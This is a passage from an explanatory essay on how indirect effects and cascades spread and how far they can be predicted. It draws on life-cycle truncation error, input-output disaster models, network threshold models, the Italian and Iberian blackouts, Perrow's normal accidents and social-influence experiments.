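Researchers have measured how much an analyst misses by following only the first few orders, though not for catastrophes. The measurements come from life-cycle assessment, in which engineers add up the energy or pollution behind a product. They usually trace the supply chain process by process, from the factory to its suppliers and their suppliers, and stop when further steps seem too small to matter. These chains run backwards, from a product to what went into it, but the effects are added up in the same way. The amount left out by stopping is called the truncation error. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, estimated that it varies by product and can be on the order of 50%.

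In a related chapter, *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, Lenzen set out the calculation for Australian industries. He used the national input–output table to find the energy behind each industry's output at every order, and then worked out how much a process-by-process study would miss if it stopped at a given order. Going as far as the second order means examining about 10,000 supply chains, and a study that did so would typically still miss 20% to 50% of the energy. The error depends heavily on the industry:

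| Industry | Missed with direct use only | Missed after first order | Missed after second order | Missed after third order | Error of the full input–output estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 17% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Petrol refining, iron and steel, concrete | 55% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| Wheat growing | 86% | 68% | 48% | 32% | 18% |
| Banking and insurance | 100% | 85% | 66% | 47% | 17% |

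A power station directly burns most of the energy that goes into its product, so the first term of the series gives nearly the whole total. A bank burns almost no energy directly, and nearly half of its energy use comes at the fourth order or beyond. If a climate shock is like the bank and does little of the final damage directly, an analyst who stops at the first order could miss most of its contribution.

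The figures in the last column of the table are surprisingly low given the quality of the data. Lenzen estimated errors of between 20% and 80% in most individual coefficients, partly because statisticians group different firms and products together. But the total adds up many coefficients, so if their errors are random, most of them cancel, leaving an error of about 10% to 20%. In a single chain, errors multiply instead. Errors in the same direction don't cancel in the total either. For example, if the true knock-on is 0.9 and the analyst sets it 10% too low, at 0.81, the total falls from 10 to 5.3. The tables also use money to represent physical quantities, which introduces error because prices differ between buyers. Lenzen lacked the price data to include this error in his figures.

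Yang and colleagues argued that lumping unlike industries together can cause more error than cutting the supply chain short, using an invented five-sector economy that makes popcorn. Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, replied that the sectors were too weakly linked for this economy to resemble a real one. Its largest eigenvalue was 0.12, and leaving out the third and all higher orders lost less than 1% of emissions. Pomponi and Lenzen then doubled the energy needs of farms and machine makers, gave the corn farms more machinery and ran the energy supply largely on corn-based fuel. The eigenvalue rose to 0.67, and the same cut lost about 41% of emissions.

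Their list of actual economies supports the higher figure. The largest eigenvalue is 0.82 for Italy, 0.71 for the United States, 0.67 for China, 0.52 for India and 0.39 for Rwanda. If these were the knock-ons in a one-sector economy, direct effects and the next three orders would supply 98% of the total in Rwanda, 75% in the United States and 55% in Italy. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the tables differ in size and what they include. Two Australian tables give about 0.65, while an earlier Australian study that treated imports and capital goods differently gave about 0.9.

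Pomponi and Lenzen's example is less decisive than their title suggests. In the strongly linked popcorn economy, a process study that ignored corn farming missed 70.8% of emissions, while lumping industries together produced an error of 70.0%. Their case therefore depends on their further point that real tables seldom combine industries as unlike as the two that Yang and colleagues merged. When Pomponi and Lenzen made those two industries more alike in the original example, the error from merging fell from 64.3% to 25.1%.

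These measurements are also circular, since the "complete" total usually comes from a model as well. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) reviewed the estimates in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis* and found that most compare a truncated study with an artificially constructed complete system. Modelling choices, such as whether a database covers services, can change the result significantly. More recently, engineers filled gaps in ecoinvent, a large database of industrial processes, by merging it with the world input–output database EXIOBASE. The estimated global warming impact rose by 7% for the median process and by 14% on average, far less than Lenzen's 50%. They corrected only the gaps they could readily identify, and expected the figure to rise. The two results also measure different things, because ecoinvent already follows its chains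 through many orders and mostly lacks whole types of input, whereas Lenzen examined what happens when a study stops at a fixed order.

The evidence suggests that stopping after one or two orders can omit anything from a few per cent to most of the total, and the analyst cannot tell which from the size of the direct effects. Filling the gap with rough data makes the estimate less precise, a tradeoff that Perkins and Suh (2019), in *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA*, frame as a choice between precision and accuracy. A full table includes everything that passes through the market, but its estimates are less precise than those from a study of a few known suppliers, which are always too low.

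### Estimating the indirect losses of a disaster

Disaster researchers use the same tables to work out what a storm or an earthquake costs beyond the buildings it destroys. *Quantifying Global Cyclone Losses* (2026) follows the usual sequence, starting with a model that combines simulated cyclone tracks with data on the location of assets to estimate the share of each asset that a storm destroys. The researchers add up this damage by industry and region and treat it as a loss of productive capacity. They then simulate a year of production in a network of suppliers and customers based on a world input–output table. The loss is the difference from a stable year without the cyclone. They can divide it into the direct part and the part that spread through the network.

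The direction in which losses spread depends on the kind of shock. When a flood closes a steelworks, carmakers run short of steel and car dealers then run short of cars. This is forward propagation, from suppliers to customers. When the flood ruins households that would have bought cars, losses spread backwards, from carmakers to steelworks to mines. A disaster usually sets off both at once, and an analyst who wants to count both needs to know how strongly each industry depends on its customers as well as its suppliers.

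*An Adaptive Regional Input-Output Model and its Application* (Hallegatte, 2008) extends the plain formula to make it more realistic for disasters. It simulates Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina, with limits on how much each industry can produce, losses that spread to both suppliers and customers, and people who adapt. In this model, the ratio of total to direct losses grows with the size of the storm, reaching two when direct losses exceed $200 billion, whereas a plain linear model gives the same ratio for every storm that hits the same industries. The result depended most on how far builders could raise their output above normal and how quickly the economy adapted, neither of which is in an input–output table.

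Later refinements mostly concern what firms do when supplies fail. In the model from *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, firms can draw on stocks of storable goods, but they cannot store electricity or water, and a shortage of either can halt all economic activity. Hallegatte and Henriet (2008), in *Assessing the Consequences of Natural Disasters on Production Networks*, broke the tables down from whole industries to single businesses, which can replace a failed supplier. Economists also use a rival family, computable general equilibrium models, in which prices change and buyers switch to other goods. Koks, Carrera and colleagues (2016) compared the two types in *Regional disaster impact analysis*, noting that earlier comparisons had been mainly theoretical and that few researchers had run both on the same region with similar data.

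### What remains of the nth-order problem

Anyone who uses the plain sum assumes that the links are known, that effects pass along them in fixed proportions, that nothing fails suddenly at a threshold, and that people do not adapt. Pomponi and Lenzen, who defend the method, warn against using it to forecast. The coefficients describe past averages, and a small change in demand need not have average effects. A factory with a month's stock of steel loses nothing from a two-week interruption but may have to close during a two-month one. Stocks, spare capacity and new suppliers make the true loss smaller than the plain sum, while bottlenecks and thresholds make it larger.

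Within those limits, the drought story fits the same form as an economy. A matrix that contains only the four links of the earlier chain gives the same 0.0003 as the multiplication rule. Now suppose that unrest disrupts markets, so that each outbreak causes another 0.2 price rises on average. Each price rise already raises the probability of unrest by 0.2, so one trip round the loop returns 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the original effect. Adding up every trip multiplies the total by 1/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.04, which brings it to 0.00031. For the loop to double the risk, each trip would have to return half of the effect. (These are average numbers of extra events, since prices can rise more than once. They approximate probabilities only while they are small.)

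The ceiling from the two-sector case also applies here, and it covers links that nobody has thought of. Suppose that a drought cannot cause a catastrophe directly, that it sets off at most 0.3 events on average, that each event sets off at most 0.3 others on average, and that none raises the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.05. The drought then leads to at most 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43 events on average and adds at most 0.021 to the probability of catastrophe, however the events are connected. But this ceiling is about 70 times the estimate from the known links, so people can still disagree widely about the risk, and somebody still has to justify the three limits.

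Futerman's claim that a mechanistic view of the world cannot deal with nth-order effects is therefore not true in general, because Leontief's method is mechanistic and covers infinitely many orders at once, including loops. Futerman's criticism of analysts who stop at the first order is stronger. Judging by Lenzen's figures, they could miss more effects than they find in a densely connected system.

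His claim would be better if it were about the links. Leontief called finding the coefficients the most demanding step, even for trade, where firms keep accounts. The United Nations project he described in his lecture was planned to cover 28 groups of countries with about 45 productive sectors each, which makes some 2,000 coefficients within a single group. He illustrated the lecture with invented figures and refused to draw conclusions from the projections, because the computer had "received fictitious inputs and necessarily issued fictitious outputs". No statistical office publishes a table of how much unrest in one country raises the chance of war in another. An analyst would have to fill most of such a table with guesses, and if those guesses put the largest eigenvalue near 1, small errors in them could change the total enormously.

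Even a perfect table of coefficients would give wrong totals if the coefficients changed with the size of the shock. For example, if a city riots only once bread passes a certain price, the coefficient from prices to unrest is close to zero for a small drought and large for a slightly worse one.

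## How thresholds and feedback produce cascades

Cascade models use thresholds instead of the fixed coefficients of the linear sum. Each part of a system fails when it reaches its threshold, and each failure pushes other parts closer to theirs. Whether failures spread depends on the branching number, which is the average number of further failures that one failure causes.

### The branching number

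Suppose one country bans grain exports, and each ban leads to 0.8 further bans on average. As in the one-sector economy, the rounds shrink and add up to a finite total, in this case five bans including the first. If each ban leads to 1.2 others, the average number of new bans grows each round and reaches roughly six in the tenth.

Even then, many cascades stop early, because a particular ban may happen to provoke no others. Suppose the number of further bans varies at random around its average m, following a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. The probability s that one ban starts a cascade that keeps growing then satisfies

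s = 1 − e^(−ms)

The term e^(−ms) is the probability that none of the bans that follow directly from the first starts a growing cascade. If m is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0. If m is 1.1, s is 18%, and it rises to 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

The branching number has the same role here as the largest eigenvalue in the linear sum, where the total became infinite once that eigenvalue reached 1. A real cascade cannot grow forever, because there are only about 200 countries. Even if nobody intervenes, the spread of bans must slow once most exporters have imposed one. The branching number can also rise during a cascade, because a government that ignored one ban may impose its own after several.

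### Watts's threshold model

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, proposed a model with only a few rules to explain why a system that has withstood many shocks sometimes collapses after one that is no larger.

1. Take a large number of nodes, which may stand for people, firms or countries, and link them at random. Two linked nodes are neighbours.
2. Give each node a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too.
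3. Make one node fail.
4. Check the other nodes in random order. Any node whose failed neighbours have reached its threshold also fails, and it never recovers.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose every country bans grain exports once at least 18% of its trading partners have done so. A country with five partners will follow a single ban, which is 20% of them, but a country with six will wait for a second, because one ban is only 17%. Watts calls a node vulnerable if the failure of a single neighbour is enough to make it fail, which is a narrower meaning than disaster researchers give the word. With an 18% threshold, the vulnerable countries are those with five partners or fewer.

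A small shock can spread through a very large network only if

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes that have k links, ρₖ is the share of those that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of links. A random link from a failed node leads to a node with k links with probability k pₖ/z, since nodes with more links are easier to reach. If that node is vulnerable, it fails and can pass the failure along its other k − 1 links. Averaging over all the possibilities gives the branching number of the early cascade, which equals the left side divided by z. The condition requires this number to exceed 1. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition by testing whether a tiny amount of failure grows from one step to the next.

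For a random network in which every node has a threshold of 0.18, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of links | Nodes with five links or fewer | Branching number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |

With one link per node, nearly every node is vulnerable, but the network consists of small separate pieces and a cascade soon reaches the edge of one. More links join the pieces together, so failures travel further. Beyond about three links per node, the main effect of adding links is to make each neighbour a smaller share of the total, so fewer nodes fail because of a single neighbour, and the branching number falls below 1 again at about 5.8 links. A disease spreads differently, because one sick neighbour is just as infectious to a person with fifty contacts as to a person with two.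 The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that an epidemic in a simple network needs an infection rate above one divided by the average number of links, while a global cascade needs a threshold below that value.

Once a cascade has taken over the vulnerable nodes, nodes that could withstand one failed neighbour have two or three, and they begin to fail as well. In Watts's simulations, cascades usually spread to the whole connected part of the network, including the majority of nodes that would have resisted the original shock. A country with twenty trading partners may therefore end up imposing a ban even though it ignored the first one.

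Cascade sizes also differ between the two ends of the range. Near the lower end, cascades come in all sizes, with larger ones steadily rarer. Near the upper end, almost every shock dies out at once, but a rare one spreads to nearly the whole network. Watts saw only one such cascade in a set of 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 links each. The other 999 shocks would have made the network look very stable, and nothing beforehand distinguished the shock that spread.

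That network had more links than the formula allows for global cascades. But the formula is exact only for infinitely large networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found that in networks of 10,000 nodes, global cascades occur well inside the region where the formula predicts none. Cascades can jump from one cluster of vulnerable nodes to another, so a network with a branching number slightly below 1 can still have a global cascade.

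Variation in nodes' thresholds makes the system more fragile, because some nodes with many links then have low thresholds and spread the failure widely. But the system is sturdier overall when nodes vary in how many links they have, because the nodes that fail easily have few links to pass the failure on through. Watts did not claim that random networks closely resemble real ones, and he had no data on the sizes of real cascades to check the predicted patterns against.

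### Two networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence. In the model, each power station is paired with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or computer also fails if it loses contact with the largest connected cluster in its own network.

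Suppose a storm destroys some power stations, and their computers fail with them. The loss cuts other stations off from the main cluster of the power grid, so they fail too. Their computers then fail, which breaks up the communication network and cuts off more computers. The power stations that rely on those computers shut down, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until a round causes no new ones.

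Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links and P the share still working at the end. For randomly linked networks,

one network: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. In the interdependent case its partner needs such a link too, hence the square. A single network keeps a working cluster as long as kp is above 1, but the pair needs kp to be at least 2.4554. (The abstract gives 2.445, which does not match the derivation.)

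A single network whose nodes average four links each breaks down gradually, collapsing completely only after it loses 75% of its nodes. Destroying 70% leaves about 9% working, and destroying 74% leaves 2%. Two interdependent networks with the same average collapse abruptly after losing 38.6%. Destroying 38% leaves about 37% of the nodes working, but destroying 40% leaves none. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* draws the same contrast between isolated and interdependent networks.

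The equations also show that such a cascade can slow down and then speed up again. After the loss of 40%, the share still working falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds. The losses keep shrinking, to about 1.4 percentage points in the eighth round, when 30% still works and an observer extrapolating from the rounds so far would expect the cascade to stop. Then the losses grow again, and by the fifteenth round nothing is left.

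In a single network, a few hubs with many links protect against random damage, because random failures are unlikely to hit them. When two networks depend on each other, a hub may rely on a partner that has only one link, and it fails if that partner fails. Buldyrev and colleagues found that networks whose nodes vary widely in their number of links were therefore more fragile when paired, although they were sturdier alone. Engineers who tested a power grid without the network it depends on would have misjudged which design was safer.

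### Italy, 2003

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a high-voltage line carrying power from Switzerland towards Italy arced to a tree and shut down. Its load moved to neighbouring lines and overloaded one of them. The Swiss operators tried to reconnect the first line and failed. They had about fifteen minutes to relieve the overload, but they took ten to call the Italian operators, and then asked for too small a cut in imports. The overloaded line heated up, sagged, and at 3:25 also arced to a tree.

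Within seconds, Italy's other connections to its neighbours shut down. The country had been importing about a quarter of its electricity, so the frequency of the current dropped. Automatic systems disconnected customers to bring demand back in line with supply, but many power plants shut themselves down to avoid damage, which made the shortage worse. About two and a half minutes after Italy separated from the rest of Europe, the whole country except Sardinia was without power.

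Every line had a threshold, and each failure shifted load to the remaining lines. Engineers already understood this mechanism well. The grid had to be able to survive the loss of any single line, and the rules required operators to make it safe again before a second failure. The response went wrong, and investigators from Europe's association of grid operators criticised the Swiss control room's lack of urgency.

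In the *Nature* version of their paper, Buldyrev and colleagues presented Italy's blackout as a case in which failures passed between power stations and the internet. The official investigation attributed the collapse to overloaded lines, falling frequency and plants that disconnected early. The blackout is good evidence that thresholds and feedback cause cascades, but weaker evidence for the loop between power stations and the internet in the paper's model.

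### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left a region of nearly 60 million people without electricity, and the last supplies returned after around 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the official final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind in Europe.

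The blackout in Spain was the first caused by excessive voltage. An alternating-current grid carries some energy, called reactive power, that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lines that carry little electricity tend to produce it and raise the voltage. Power plants have relays, automatic switches that disconnect them when the voltage passes a set level. Many plants in southern Spain were absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage up at the others.

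The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:03 | Power swings back and forth across the grid; operators damp the swings |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
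| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The last link to France fails and the system collapses |

The operators' first response contributed to what followed. They damped the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. They switched their reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, by hand. When the voltage began to climb at 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

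Most of the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the plants absorbed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) less when their output fell by 500 megawatts. The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars when they disconnected. The conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but the panel found their support ineffective. The automatic defence system then disconnected customers, as it had in Italy. Disconnecting customers is the right remedy for a shortage of power, but here it also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, and it could not stop the voltage from rising.

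Over about ten months, the panel of 49 experts reconstructed the mechanism of the blackout in convincing detail and drew a tree of interacting causes with no single root, but it could not reconstruct every link. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that owners had no fault recordings for some plants, so the panel could not determine why those plants disconnected. The clocks on different instruments did not agree closely enough to establish the exact order of events, and some failures may be missing from the list.

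The engineers had not been looking for this kind of cascade, and studies had mostly examined cascades of overloaded lines, as in Italy. Albustami and Taha point out that standard safety checks examine the voltage on the main grid after it has settled, while the relays respond within moments to the voltage inside a plant or its local network. Before the Granada plants disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. The European scale for classifying incidents was also too slow. An extract from the final report in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) notes that the earlier power swings met none of its criteria for a violation. The dangerously high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation either, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

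Some of this was foreseeable. HuffPost's *Fin de la investigación europea del apagón* reports that nobody monitored in real time how far the reactive power from power stations fell short of what the grid operator expected. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of the big utilities' association claims that the operator, Red Eléctrica, had received several earlier warnings about voltage control. Her members have an interest in blaming the operator, since the panel criticised their power stations too. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator later warned that the procedure for restoring power had never been fully tested.

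Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism in a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points. Their method flagged every event that went on to make another plant disconnect within the relays' reaction time. This shows a mechanistic model can represent such a cascade and warn of it. But they built the method after learning from the blackout which voltages to watch, and they tested it only on simulated grids.

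### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He was responding to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed.

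Perrow's theory has two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with no slack or chance to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom causes another to fail before anyone notices. The parts of a dam interact in fairly simple ways, although they are tightly coupled. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

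Tight coupling raises the branching number, since people have less time to stop a failure before it causes others. Interactive complexity means an analyst's list of links is incomplete. Safety devices can make both problems worse, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact with others. In Spain, the relays that protected individual plants helped bring down the grid. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and the 2025 blackout suggests he underestimated how many ways their parts can interact.

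Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, challenged this pessimism. They studied organisations that seemed to meet both conditions but had very few serious accidents, among them US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electricity grid of a Californian utility. In these high-reliability organisations, several people checked the same task, crews trained constantly and staff reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem could take decisions whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing.

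The dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents. Perrow expected accidents to be rare, so a long safe period does not refute him, and his critics can explain any accident by saying that the organisation fell short of high reliability. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. This should have been a favourable case for the Berkeley group, since the military had ample money and strict discipline and there had been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan found a long series of dangerous near misses, some involving the safety systems themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

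The Berkeley findings still show that complexity and tight coupling do not determine how often accidents happen, but the findings apply poorly to the drought story. An aircraft carrier's crew works under one command, lands planes many times a day and can learn from small errors. No single organisation runs the world's grain markets, banks and armies, and nobody can practise handling a global collapse by experiencing one.

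### Chains and mechanisms

Chain analysis follows one path from a cause to a harm and multiplies the effects along it. Mechanistic analysis specifies the rules by which parts of a system affect one another and works out the consequences, whether or not the effects can be divided into separate paths. A causal chain is one kind of mechanism, and the models of Watts and of Buldyrev and colleagues describe mechanisms that are not chains.

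Suppose a country has six trading partners and imposes a ban once at least 18% of them have done so. An analyst who studies each partner separately finds that its ban makes no difference, because one partner in six is below the threshold. Each partner's ban adds zero to the probability that the country imposes its own, so multiplying the increases along any causal path that includes this step also gives zero. But if two partners impose bans, the country always follows. An analyst who applies the threshold rule can predict this without any more data.

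Futerman infers that a mechanistic view of the world cannot deal with nth-order effects because they are difficult to trace. Watts's model shows a gap in this inference. Tracing a chain of causes doesn't work in the model, because the effect of one failure depends on which others have already happened, but the mechanism is a single rule. The Spanish investigation supports the same point, since the panel explained the blackout without knowing the cause or exact order of every disconnection.

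Threshold models are of limited use to analysts of existential risk because nobody has a list of the thresholds at which governments ban exports or go to war. Engineers can look up the voltage at which most relays are meant to disconnect a plant, though many settings in Spain differed from the requirements. Small errors in a threshold also matter a great deal. In a random network with an average of six links per node, a threshold of 0.18 gives a branching number of 0.91, while 0.16 gives 1.71, so an analyst who overestimated governments' threshold by two percentage points would call a fragile system safe.

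Futerman criticized a worldview that is both "mechanistic" and "predictable". A system can be mechanistic without being predictable in practice. In Watts's model, someone with a complete map of the network and every node's threshold could calculate exactly which nodes a given shock would bring down. With only the averages, they could calculate whether global cascades were possible, but not whether the next shock would start one.

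## How far ahead a cascade can be predicted

An engineer who understands how failures spread may still be unable to predict the effects of the next shock. Small errors in the starting data can grow, chance can decide which path a cascade takes, the analyst may have left out real links, and people may change the links by reacting to the shock or to the forecast. More research would help greatly with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

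### Small errors that grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in the state of the simulated atmosphere from an earlier printout. The computer worked with six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so he entered one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first and then drifted away, although the program contained no randomness. The difference doubled about every four simulated days, and by sometime in the second month the two runs had nothing in common. In 1963 Lorenz published a system of just three equations that shows the same behavior, which mathematicians now call chaos.

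Suppose that an error has size δ at the start, doubles every T days, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size Δ. The forecast is then good for

t = T × log₂(Δ/δ)

Lorenz's rounding error was about one part in 4,000, so it had to double 12 times to become as large as the number itself. At four days per doubling, that takes 48 days, which fits what he saw. An error of 1% that doubles at each step reaches 64% after six steps and 128% after seven. Better measurement extends the prediction only a little, because the number of predictable steps grows with the logarithm of the precision. Instruments a hundred times as precise add log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or fewer than seven steps.

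The real atmosphere may be harder to forecast than that. In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in the instruments extends the forecast by less than the last. If halving the error once adds four days, halving it again adds two, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds eight days. If he is right, weather can't be forecast more than roughly two weeks ahead, however good the data are. Lorenz's argument is the best support from physics for the strong reading of Futerman's claim, that no amount of research would help.

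But in some systems differences do not grow. In a linear economy, a 1% error in the size of the drought is still a 1% error in the total loss, at every order. In a chain of export bans, the error grows with each round. If one ban starts the chain and each leads to 1.2 others on average, an analyst who assumes 1.25 will expect nine new bans in the tenth round instead of six, and twice the correct number by the seventeenth. A threshold can be worse than either, since an error of a penny in the price of bread may make a forecast of riots wrong.

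Nobody has measured how fast errors double between a failed harvest and a war, so the formula gives no horizon for the drought story. It does show that a horizon is a length of time, not a number of causal steps. An analyst may be able to follow twenty steps in a stable system and not even one in an unstable system.

### Chance in what spreads

To measure how much a social cascade depends on chance, researchers would have to run it several times from the same starting conditions. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with pop songs. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned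 the other visitors to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each of these worlds and 1,400 in the group that saw no counts. The first time, the songs appeared in random order. The second time, visitors who saw the counts also saw the songs ranked by downloads, which raised their chance of listening to the most popular song from about 20% to almost 50%.

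In both experiments, the counts made success more unequal and more variable from world to world. Salganik and colleagues judged a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. Unpredictability, measured as the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds, was about 50% higher in the second experiment, which they attributed to stronger influence. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, later noted that this increase falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The difference between seeing counts and not seeing them was significant in both experiments.

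The 2006 paper calls this unpredictability inherent to the process, because knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. This is too strong if it means that no information could. Each world had different visitors, arriving in a different order, and someone who knew every visitor's taste and when they arrived might have foreseen which song would win. But no record company could collect that information in advance, so the outcome remains unpredictable in practice.

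Later experiments mostly found the same effect, though not under all conditions. Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 older and more international visitors and again found that counts made success less predictable. The effect looked smaller, perhaps because these visitors each listened to twice as many songs. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, found the same pattern with computer-generated pictures of hybrid animals. However, they had only 549 voters spread over 16 worlds, about half as many as planned, and they changed their measure of unpredictability after registering it. They also describe a laboratory study that found no effect of social influence. It used only ten songs, so everyone had time to try them all and didn't need to copy anyone.

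Predictability also depends on how a website uses the counts. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a mathematical model of such a market and finds that it becomes predictable if the site ranks songs by quality instead of popularity. People still copy one another, but their copying now pushes the best songs further ahead. Whoever controls the system's design could therefore make its outcomes less unpredictable.

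Political opinions resemble the unrest in the drought story more than pop songs do. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. In the first, participants answered 20 questions on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree was not the same in every world.

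People's opinions without influence were a poor guide to the outcome, correlating with the final party split at only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The answers of the first ten people in a world correlated with the later split at 0.67, which accounts for about 45%. Macy and colleagues had chosen issues on which few people already held views, so the results probably overstate how easily opinion could have gone the other way on an old dispute such as taxation. They apply better to a new crisis, when people don't yet know what position their side takes.

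Researchers cannot rerun events outside the laboratory, so they have to ask how much of the variation they can explain. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often users would repost a link on Twitter. They used 852 million posts made by about 51 million users in a single month, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last week. Their measure, R², is the share of the variation in cascade size that a model accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average.

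| What the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the link, including its past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | close to 0.2 |
| The above, with topics and the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million posts with complete data | 0.48 |

A single feature, the average number of reposts the user had received, predicted almost as well as all the features combined. Martin and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining variation was probably due to luck rather than missing data. They could not rule out that a better model would predict more accurately, so they also simulated eight billion cascades in an artificial network of seven million users, where they knew everything except the random outcomes.

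When all posts were equally catchy, a forecaster with perfect knowledge achieved an R² of about 0.93. When catchiness varied by just 15% between posts, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact figure for each post, probably because a few catchier posts produce very large and erratic cascades. In another set of runs, R² also fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of catchiness rose from 20% to 30%.

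R² gives a lot of weight to the largest cascades. Fewer than 3% of the posts reached ten or more reposts, so always predicting "fewer than ten" would have been right more than 97% of the time. That forecast would be useless for studying catastrophes because it would miss all the rare cases that matter.

Forecasters do much better once a cascade has begun. The first ten answers in the political experiment are one example, and Martin and colleagues describe several studies that predict a post's final popularity from its early spread. Computer scientists keep improving these methods. *AutoCas* (2025) applies language models by treating the record of who shared a post as a kind of text, and reports better predictions than competing methods. Such forecasts may help in deciding when to intervene, though not in deciding which shocks to prevent. A government watching export bans spread over several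 weeks could use one, but Spain's grid operators had too little time, with less than half a minute between the first large disconnection and the collapse.

### Links missing from the list

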